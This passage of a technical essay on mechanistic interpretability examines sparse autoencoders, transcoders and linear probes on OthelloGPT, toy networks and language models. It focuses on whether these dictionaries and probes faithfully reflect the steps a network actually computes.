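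This result is stronger than a failure to find features, because the latents matched variables that any correct solution would seem to need. A researcher who stopped at the correlation would have reported finding a counter. Menon and colleagues suggest adding a term to the SAE's loss that rewards causal effects. In their preliminary tests, this often produced interpretable latents that had causal effects.

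### Looking for an Othello board

Othello has a larger set of variables with known values. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change squares all over the board.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activation vectors, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far, from which it predicts the next one. Li and colleagues could still read the board from its activation vectors with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work as well, if the squares are labelled "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than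 "black", "white" and "empty". In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), linear probes got 99.4% of squares right.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, decoded the Othello board linearly even from a one-layer model, but found that only the deeper models used this representation to choose moves, mainly in their middle layers.

The usual probes learn a separate direction for each combination of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that this ignores the distinction between squares and colours. Its probe has one short vector for each square and another for each label, and combines them through weights that all the squares share. Cao and colleagues fitted such a probe, and it classified 99.2% of squares correctly with 58% as many parameters as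 the separate probes. So even here, where every variable has a direction, a list of the directions leaves out a regularity in how they are arranged.

In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues tested whether an SAE would find these directions without labels. They trained their own OthelloGPT, with the same 512 dimensions, and an SAE with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. A linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 combinations of a square and a label, all but the 12 on the four central squares. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

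Only 9 of the 180 had a latent that did as well, and all nine latents detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest property of a square to work out, because a square is empty until someone plays there. Of the latents that detected whose disc was on a square, the best reached 0.86, and it tracked a corner, where discs can never change colour.

Some researchers objected that the SAE's encoder and decoder shared their weights, which may have made its dictionary worse. Huben tried separate weights and found a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4. Others questioned the choice of layer, because by the sixth layer the model may represent which moves are legal more strongly than it represents individual discs. SAEs on earlier layers found more square detectors. After both changes, Huben revised the count from 9 to 33 of 180.

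Another concern was undertraining. Huben's model made illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT, and the SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained. One critic thought 10 or even 100 times as much training data would be reasonable. But a separate group had trained SAEs of several sizes on the sixth layer of the original model and got very similar results, so undertraining probably doesn't fully explain them.

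The most interesting objection was that single squares may not be the right features. If discs of the same colour often occur in runs, using one latent for a whole run can be sparser than using one for each disc. One of Huben's latents was indeed active when all five squares from F2 to F6 were white. This is close to absorption, where a latent for a specific case takes over from latents for its more general parts. Huben replied that this supports his point, because the probes had shown that the network represents the board in a way humans can understand, and an SAE could find many interpretable latents and still miss that representation.

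Othello positions are also hard to represent sparsely. Each position specifies the contents of all 64 squares, so a dictionary with one latent per occupied square would need dozens of active latents late in a game. Huben accepted an average of 122 active latents for this reason. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the number of active latents in an Othello model with 128 dimensions sometimes came close to 128, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of an early SAE on a 512-dimensional language-model layer. The guarantees that Cui and colleagues prove for very sparse features don't cover an Othello board, even if every fact about it has its own direction.

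### Reading the board from several latents at once

If the SAE has latents for runs and other patterns, several of them together should still reveal the board state. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) made this testable in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained over 500 SAEs on an Othello model and over 500 on a chess model, and scored each SAE in two ways.

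Coverage is the stricter score. For each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", it uses the F1 score of the single latent that best detects the fact, then averages these scores over all facts. It is similar to Huben's test. Board reconstruction allows many latents to contribute. It first uses 1,000 games to find the latents that are reliable for each fact, meaning that the fact is true at least 95% of the time when the latent is active. Then, on 1,000 other games, it predicts that a fact is true if any of its reliable latents is active. A latent for a run of five white discs can't score well on coverage, since each of the five squares often holds a white disc when the full run is absent, but it can help reconstruct all five squares.

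Some of the chess latents responded to relations between pieces rather than to individual squares, such as one that was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on which facts the researcher thinks to list, and that another way of reading the board from the latents could give quite different results.

Cao and colleagues later applied these scores to eight SAEs of different types on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents and roughly 220 active at a time. The F1 for board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The best SAE therefore preserved most of the board in individually reliable latents, which supports the view that the single-square test was too narrow. SAE type alone probably doesn't explain the range, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen's collection and the other three were trained differently.

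An ideal code would need at most 64 active latents to describe the board, but the SAEs with the better score used more than three times as many. Some of the extra latents may describe other things that the model tracks, such as recent moves. By the standards set out at the start, the board is easy to decode from the best SAE, but the description is not short.

### Rules for latents on a smaller board

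The latents could also represent steps in choosing a move rather than facts about the board. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for simple rules that predict when each latent is active. The model was a six-layer transformer with 128 dimensions that played on a 6×6 board. On average, 99.6% of its top k predictions were legal, where k is the number of legal moves in the position.

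Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE for the output of each layer, all with 8,192 latents. Replacing any one MLP or layer output with its sparse version left accuracy between 99.3% and 99.6%. Zhang argues that this accuracy rules out poor training, so any latents that remain hard to interpret must reflect the model's own representations. That doesn't quite follow, because Zhang trained the dictionaries to predict the next move accurately, not to match the layer's activation vectors, and a transcoder can match a model's outputs through different steps.

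Zhang then fitted a decision tree for each latent, which predicts whether the latent is active from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. The trees could draw on about 700 questions, such as whether a square holds an opponent's disc or whether the last move was on square 18, and each prediction used at most ten. The table gives the share of latents whose trees reached an F1 above 0.99, which is nearly perfect, and above 0.90.

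| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang emphasizes the steady fall in nearly perfect matches and concludes that the early layers use simple local facts while later layers form complex, distributed representations. But the share above 0.90 falls only until layer 3 for transcoders and then rises again, and for SAEs it is higher in the middle layers than at the start. Zhang notes, however, that many of the looser matches in the last layer come from deep trees that a person can't really read.

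The last layer is also unusual because its codes are hardly sparse. Its transcoder used an average of 228 active latents and its SAE 256, in a space of only 128 dimensions. Zhang found that changing the weight of the sparsity penalty had almost no effect on the number of active latents. The low share in this layer may therefore reflect the training method more than the model.

### Missing descriptions or missing rules

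A tree may match a latent poorly because the tree is too simple or because the list of questions leaves out what the latent responds to. Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which combines 100 trees and can represent more complicated rules. For about 70% of the latents, both the single tree and the forest passed 0.90. Only the forest passed for 13% of transcoder latents and 8% of SAE latents. Neither passed for 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of SAE latents, and such latents were more common in the later layers.

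Zhang takes the last group as a sign of missing descriptions. This is plausible, because the later layers have to compute which moves are legal. The questions Zhang describes cover the number of legal moves and how they are spread over the board, but apparently not whether a move on a particular square is legal. A latent that represents whether one such move is legal would therefore count as interpretable only if a tree could reconstruct the rule from the discs.

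That is difficult even for a corner. A move there can trap discs in three directions, with one to four discs in each, so 12 patterns make it legal. A tree that checks each line square by square, working outwards from the corner, can need up to 15 checks, or 16 if it also checks that the corner is empty. Zhang's trees, including each tree in the forest, were limited to ten, so a sensible latent could fail both tests.

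An easy check would be to add a question about whether each square is a legal move. If the late latents then matched simple rules, the earlier failure to match would have been due to the vocabulary. If they still didn't, a distributed representation would become more likely, although some latents may be arbitrary products of training. Zhang's results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

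Zhang also changed latents directly to see whether the model uses them. In one experiment, one latent in the first transcoder identified the last move as square 32, and another identified it as square 18. The real move was 32, and Zhang swapped the two latents' values. The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Unlike the latents that Menon and colleagues tested, these clearly had the effect their labels suggest.

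Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Nine transcoder latents in layer 4 had rules that involved an opponent's disc on square 8. Setting all nine to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%. But the probability of two moves that need the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The model may hold the state of the square in several places, or later layers may restore it.

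All six of Zhang's experiments used a single game, and Zhang chose the latents and positions by hand. The experiments show that some latents matter in some positions, but not what share of the latents matter or whether those with simple rules matter more to the model than the rest.

### A bag of heuristics

There may be no single rule to find. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues described OthelloGPT as having learned "a bag of heuristics". On this account, the model has many small rules, each for a particular place on the board, instead of one procedure for trapping discs. Researchers have suggested similar accounts of arithmetic in language models.

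Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give an example from that work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A neuron in an early layer follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as "theirs". This is often right, because a move to A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't check the discs' colours, so it can be wrong when the move trapped discs in another direction. Other neurons presumably correct these errors.

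Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and used causal interventions to confirm that the model relies on them. Singh and colleagues extended this by fitting decision trees to every MLP neuron. Zhang reports that trees at most four questions deep fit nearly half the neurons in layer 5 reasonably well, with an R² above 0.7. So at least some of the larger model's late computation can be read as rules without an SAE.

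If this account is right, the correct explanation could be a long list of patterns. Exactly 960 patterns on the 8×8 board make a move legal, counting each possible combination of move square, direction and number of trapped discs. Each MLP layer in OthelloGPT has 2,048 neurons, so a single layer would have room for a separate detector for every pattern. Such a network would judge legality perfectly from a correct board by checking it against the list.

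A person can generate all 960 patterns from one sentence of the rules. That sentence would be a good summary of what the network computes, but it would misrepresent how the network computes it unless the network also shares some machinery between squares. The shared structure in the board probes suggests that the network may share machinery for storing the board. There is less evidence that it does so for applying the rules.

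A detector for one pattern is meaningful by itself, unlike a neuron in the modular-addition networks, and removing it should mainly affect the moves that depend on that pattern. The interventions by Lin and colleagues fit this description, at least for the neurons they tested.

A probe can decode the board accurately, and the model can use that board, even if the model updates it with a bag of heuristics that are only approximately right. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games with OthelloGPT, and 885 were legal throughout. They also cite Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of that version's moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced were invalid.

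## Sparse replacements that reach the right output by different steps

A transcoder can match a layer's output accurately, with few active latents, and still compute that output by steps the network doesn't use. It seems better suited than an SAE to recovering an algorithm because it must contain some way of computing the layer's output from its input, while an SAE can list the variables a layer holds without showing how the network computed them.

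### Why a transcoder seems better suited

In the pizza network, the MLP turns a half angle into a full angle. An SAE trained on the MLP's output receives only the full angle, while a transcoder receives the half angle and has to double it.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE in a testbed where the correct directions are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder, and its reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The SAE did worse even though it had the easier task of reconstructing its own input. The transcoder's directions were still well off the true ones, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°.

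A transcoder can match a layer's outputs perfectly without performing the same operation. For one circle of the pizza network, a transcoder could have one latent for each of the midpoint's 118 possible directions, activate only the latent that best matches the midpoint, and write a point at twice that latent's angle. It would give the right output for every pair of numbers, but it would do so by looking up the doubled angle in a table.

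In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits that he underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes a model's state, so badly chosen latents can make the computation hard to follow without misrepresenting what the state contains. A transcoder replaces part of the computation, and it can be sparse, accurate and easy to label while using a different mechanism from the original model.

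### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated point

Olah demonstrates this with a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It needs two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily learns the network's own solution, with one latent per neuron.

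Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that responds specifically to p and outputs p. The latents for the first three numbers also rotated so that they were inactive on p. The network has no unit for p and processes p like any other input.

Suppose the new latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds it to each of the first three outputs. These weights are rounder numbers than the trained ones, but they work the same way.

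| | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active on p | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃), each equal to 1 | one latent, equal to 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 |
| First three outputs on p | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| First three outputs if x₁ falls to 0.9 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The network and the transcoder produce identical outputs on p, but each output depends on a single input in the network and on all three inputs in the transcoder.

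The sparsity penalty favours the wrong version because that version needs one active latent on p instead of three. An SAE merges "starts with S" into its latent for "short" for a similar reason. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, memorization depended on their product.

His measure of memorization starts with what a latent adds to the output when the input is p. It projects this contribution onto the direction of p, subtracts the contribution's largest component along any one of the first three axes, and counts negative results as zero. A latent that adds (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or 0.73, while one that adds (1, 0, 0) scores zero because 0.58 − 1 is negative. Olah calls the measure crude and describes the whole note as preliminary.

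Language models are trained on a lot of repeated text, so the conditions for this failure are probably common. But the models also memorize some of that text, and in those cases a latent for the repeated passage is correct. The latent alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the kind of difference in the last row of the table. A layer's Jacobian at a given input lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the example transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two:

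‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating this in full takes a lot of compute, but one can estimate it with little compute by changing the input slightly in a random direction and comparing the two responses. The penalty removed the latent for p, although the latents for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

Comparing Jacobians would also detect the lookup table for the pizza network. If the midpoint moves slightly around the circle, the correct output moves twice as far, but the table's output stays fixed until a different latent activates. The two outputs change in the same way only when the midpoint moves towards or away from the centre. For an ideal doubling operation, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though the outputs agree for every pair of numbers.

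A transcoder can do well on this test without being faithful if it uses latents with large weights and very negative offsets, since these have steep slopes but are rarely active. Perfect agreement may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A good explanation should leave out the small ones, so it is unclear how closely the Jacobians should match.

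Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in real transcoders. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians was only about 0.3. Latents whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached about 0.05. The others were also less likely to reappear when training started from a different seed.

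So most of this dictionary seems to explain little about how the layer responds to small changes. But the test may somewhat underrate latents that summarize many neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from single neurons, including the interference that Olah would leave out. The test also covers only small changes to the input.

### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

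The absolute-value network has only one layer. Over several layers, a dictionary can also leave out whole steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

Here z₁ holds the values of the latents that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions they write at layer 3. In circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with these latents and draw a graph of how the active latents affect one another and the answer.

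The cross-layer design makes the graphs simpler because several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent for it at each layer. In graphs of one example prompt, the average path from input to answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

But a shorter path can hide steps that the model takes. On a prompt about the capitals Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph from per-layer transcoders had Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. None of this appeared in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

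Georg Lange and colleagues tested this on a network whose steps they had set by hand, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

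e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and d are true and b and c are false, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If only one XOR is true, the four values add up to 1 and i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but it replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. It used eight first-layer latents, and none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Four of the first-layer latents each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four handled inputs for which at least one XOR is false.

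Cutting the connection between the network's layers breaks the computation, so the network does not work this way. A set of per-layer transcoders got the steps right. Its second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, although the original inputs were still available to them.

The training loss favours the shortcut, which has only one active latent on the input above. A dictionary that followed the network would have three, for e, h and i. If the loss counts only active latents, as in a TopK dictionary, an active latent can write to any number of later layers without adding to the count.

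Ameisen and colleagues' penalty takes the size of a latent's output into account, but it treats everything the latent writes as one long vector. Writing equally strongly to N layers makes that vector only √N times as long as writing to one. A latent that writes to nine layers therefore incurs three times the penalty of a single-layer latent, or less where the penalty levels off at high values. Nine separate latents would incur nine times the penalty.

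Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and then adding the lengths together, which would raise the factor for the single latent from √N to N. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another suggestion is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest jumps but still allow shorter ones.

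A single cross-layer latent is a good description when two layers each add part of the same feature and neither depends on the other's result. To distinguish this from a two-step circuit, Lange and colleagues recommend blocking the earlier layer's effect on the later one. The behaviour should fail only if the later layer depends on the earlier one.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence that this happens in language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also traced Gemma 2 2B's answers to several dozen prompts. Nearly all the direct contributions to the answers came from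 the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer ones. The Gemma transcoders came from different groups, so other differences in training may explain some of this gap.

The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B that could divide 360 active latents freely among 36 layers. It used the most latents in layer 16, which is hard to reconstruct. But it used nearly as many (13.8) in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early latents can write to later layers while taking up few of the active latents available. The result shows that this incentive has an effect, but early latents could also be carrying features that really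 do persist across layers.

Lange and colleagues also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a memorized phrase from the MIT software licence. The model correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combined two groups of latents, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for present-tense verbs. The verb latents were not specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

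The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents. It connected the "sell" latents mostly to the first two layers, as if the model had memorized the phrase. I favour the per-layer account because steering the verb latents affected the model on this prompt. But this doesn't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be the faithful one.

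### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can work around the missing ground truth by choosing a task already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of two-digit years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

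Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents, 79 of them active on average. When the transcoder replaced the model's MLPs, token accuracy was 59%. Goodfire traced the prompt about 1711, selected the most influential latents, and calculated how each affected the logit of every possible final year for every starting year.

The results partly matched the known mechanism. Several influential latents promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones, and some were active in ordinary text just before the larger numbers in a sequence. Circuit tracing found these latents without the hand-designed experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed.

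Other latents didn't much resemble the neurons. The most influential latent for the answer 18 promoted years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. One latent had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Goodfire suspects that testing other starting years would reveal many more such narrow latents. One fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and another promoted even years after odd ones.

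The narrow latents may be a lookup table that has replaced a numerical comparison. However, Goodfire selected them using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, and a latent that is important for 1711 is more likely to be specific to 11. Some latents also behaved differently in ordinary text. For example, the one that affected the logits only after 11 was active in text with a wide range of numbers. Comparing the two studies therefore shows that circuit tracing can find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but leaves open whether the narrow latents misrepresent it.

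### What tests of faithfulness can detect

Olah's main reply to the general worry is that a transcoder has little room to diverge from the network's own steps, because it must predict the network's true state after every layer and has only one nonlinearity to do it with. He compares this to two programs that sort a list differently, which would probably have to become the same program if their memory had to match after every step.

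This is a good argument against large divergences in per-layer transcoders. But the constraint applies between layers, so it doesn't determine how a transcoder computes its output within a layer, as the absolute-value example shows. It also protects less against divergence in cross-layer transcoders. In the Boolean network, the dictionary produced the correct state after each layer, but it computed the second state from the original inputs rather than from the first state.

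Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs by how much influence passes through latents rather than through reconstruction errors, which appear as separate nodes. A high score means the graph leaves little out, but the steps could still be wrong. The Boolean shortcut makes no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect score.

A commenter on the Boolean study argued that faithfulness matters because it lets us predict behaviour in unfamiliar cases, and so proposed testing the dictionary on inputs other than 1 and −1. This test could expose a bad shortcut but miss a good one. For example, a cross-layer dictionary could have four first-layer latents that copy e, f, g and h, and four more that write directly to i. One of the latents that write to i is ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), and the other three differ only in the signs of (a − b) and (c − d).

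| a, b, c, d | i in the network | i in the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1, with e to h set to zero before the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The two agree on every input between −1 and 1, including the fractions that neither was designed for. In that range, i is above zero only if both pairs contribute, and both formulas then reduce to the same sum. They disagree on some inputs outside that range and when someone changes the state between the layers. The trained dictionary might fail sooner than this hand-built one. Passing a test on new inputs is evidence that predictions will hold for similar inputs, but it doesn't identify the steps that produce the output.

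Interventions come closest to testing the steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that these tests are partly independent of the dictionary, because researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. In its example, researchers replace a latent for Texas with one for California, and the original model's answer changes to Sacramento. If the dictionary had misrepresented the computation, its predictions about these interventions would tend to fail.

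Intervention tests don't always expose a sparse replacement that skips one of the network's steps. Suppose we remove from the network's first-layer output everything that the trained Boolean dictionary's latent for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) writes there. This sets e and h to zero, and the network's answer changes from true to false. The dictionary also predicts that the answer depends on this latent, so the test appears to confirm the dictionary. We discover the missing step only by checking what the dictionary predicts when e and h change but the latent stays active.

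Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests of this kind. In their graphs, the influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the version with the dictionary, then compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, they usually changed several latents together and used the layer that gave the largest effect. These results support the broad outline of many graphs, especially over a few layers, but are much weaker evidence for each separate step in a long chain.

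## What a successful or failed linear probe shows about an algorithm

A linear probe shows only that someone can read a variable from a network's activation vectors. Unlike a transcoder, it doesn't stand in for any part of the network, so it can't replace the network's steps with different ones. Researchers can still go wrong by assuming that the variables they can read are the ones the network's algorithm uses.

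### 113 probes for one circle

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 and stores each of the 113 possible results, called residues, on a circle of radius 1, with residue r at the angle 2πr/113. A probe can detect r using the direction that points at it. Each residue s then scores cos(2π(r − s)/113), which is 1 for r itself and at most 0.9985 for any other residue, so a threshold between those two values detects r perfectly.

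A linear probe can detect each of the 113 residues because a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest. A researcher could train 113 probes, find that all succeed, and report 113 features, although the network holds one variable in two dimensions. The researcher could discover this by comparing the probe directions, which all lie in one plane.

The detectors are also sensitive to noise. Along a probe's direction, the residue it detects is only about 0.0015 of the radius from its nearest neighbours, so random noise of 1% of the radius would make the probe nearly useless for telling them apart. Its accuracy could still look high, because a probe that always answers "no" is right for 112 of the 113 residues, or 99.1%.

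A single probe that chooses among all 113 residues is much more accurate. It compares neighbouring residues along the circle, where they are 0.056 apart, and would be right about 99.5% of the time with the same noise. The score therefore depends on how the researcher defines the probe's task as well as on the network.

### Parity on the same circle

Suppose the researcher asks whether the residue is even or odd. With the residues in their usual order, even and odd ones alternate around the circle. A straight line divides the circle into two arcs of consecutive residues, so the best line classifies only 58 of the 113 correctly, one more than labeling them all even. A linear probe therefore fails to recover the parity, even though the position on the circle determines it.

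The result changes if the network uses frequency 56 instead of frequency 1. Each residue then lies just under half a turn from the one before, so adding 2 to a residue moves it one place short of a full turn. The even residues therefore occupy 57 neighbouring places, and the odd residues the other 56. A single line separates the two groups perfectly, with a gap of 0.056.

Addition modulo 113 doesn't require computing parity. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the task doesn't favour one frequency over another. Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm at different frequencies, with a parity probe succeeding on one and failing on the other. These results would not show that the first network computes parity or that the second lacks the information.

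### Quotients that the answer doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found variables of this kind in transformers trained on a task with an obvious formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position in the base-B form of N. The formula is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 95 in base 6 is 235. For D = 1, the formula divides 95 by 6 to get 15.83, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder after dividing by 6, which is 3.

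Three 10-layer transformers, trained on numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. Linear probes could also read every intermediate value in the formula. The table gives the share of variance (R²) explained by the best probe and by a linear regression on N, B and D alone.

| Quantity | Best place to read it | R² of probe | R² from N, B and D |
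|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | the token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | the token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | the token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities are easiest to read in the order in which the formula needs them. This doesn't establish that the network works through the formula step by step, because the same probes also did well on the networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. Training closed 98% of the gap between the initial R² and a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but at most 33% for the two quotients.

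To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat changed what the output positions read from the token for D. They ran a second prompt, the donor, which differed from the original in only one of N, B and D, and gave the output positions the donor's information from that token, leaving everything else unchanged. A donor with a different N or B never changed the answer, although it should have if the output positions were reading a quotient there. When only D differed, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions evidently read from this token which digit to report, rather than a quotient.

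The timing doesn't fit the formula either. Stopping the output positions from attending to this token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotients are still readable there. Doing the same in only the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73%. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. A set with about a fifth of the candidate routes achieved 93.4% accuracy, with N, B and D reaching the output positions mostly by separate routes.

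Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the route from the token for D to the output, and don't say that the network never computes the formula. That route matters because D comes last in the test prompts. Positions in the transformer can't read from later ones, so no position before D can hold a quotient that depends on D, and a quotient at the token for D can reach the answer only by this route. If the network uses a quotient, it probably computes it at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyse in detail.

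They suggest that the unused quotients may be by-products. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output may also run at the token for D, where the model doesn't use the result. The one-layer Othello model may be similar, since the board can be decoded from it but has little effect on its moves.

### Carries that probes can read but nobody can change

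In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, while it added numbers of two, four or six digits. The study compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. At the last token of the prompt, linear probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the early checkpoint and 74% in the final model. Always guessing the more common value would give 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was only 57% and 61%, respectively.

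Even the higher scores don't require the model to represent a carry. If the digits are random, guessing the carry from just one of the two digits in the column to the right is correct 75% of the time. For example, a 9 produces a carry nine times out of ten, and a 0 never does. The comparison is rough because Dalton balanced the problems by number of carries, but a probe that detected only one digit could do about as well as these did.

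Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 47 + 38, for example, the units produce a carry, and without it the answer would be 75 instead of 85. The intervention moved the activation vector along the probe's direction to the average position for the opposite carry:

h′ = h + (m − h·u)u

Here h is the activation vector, u is the probe's direction, and m is the average component of h along u for the opposite carry. A successful intervention would make the model favour 75. Relative to equally large changes along random perpendicular directions, the intervention changed the log-probability by 0.004 in the early checkpoint and −0.002 in the final model, both indistinguishable from zero.

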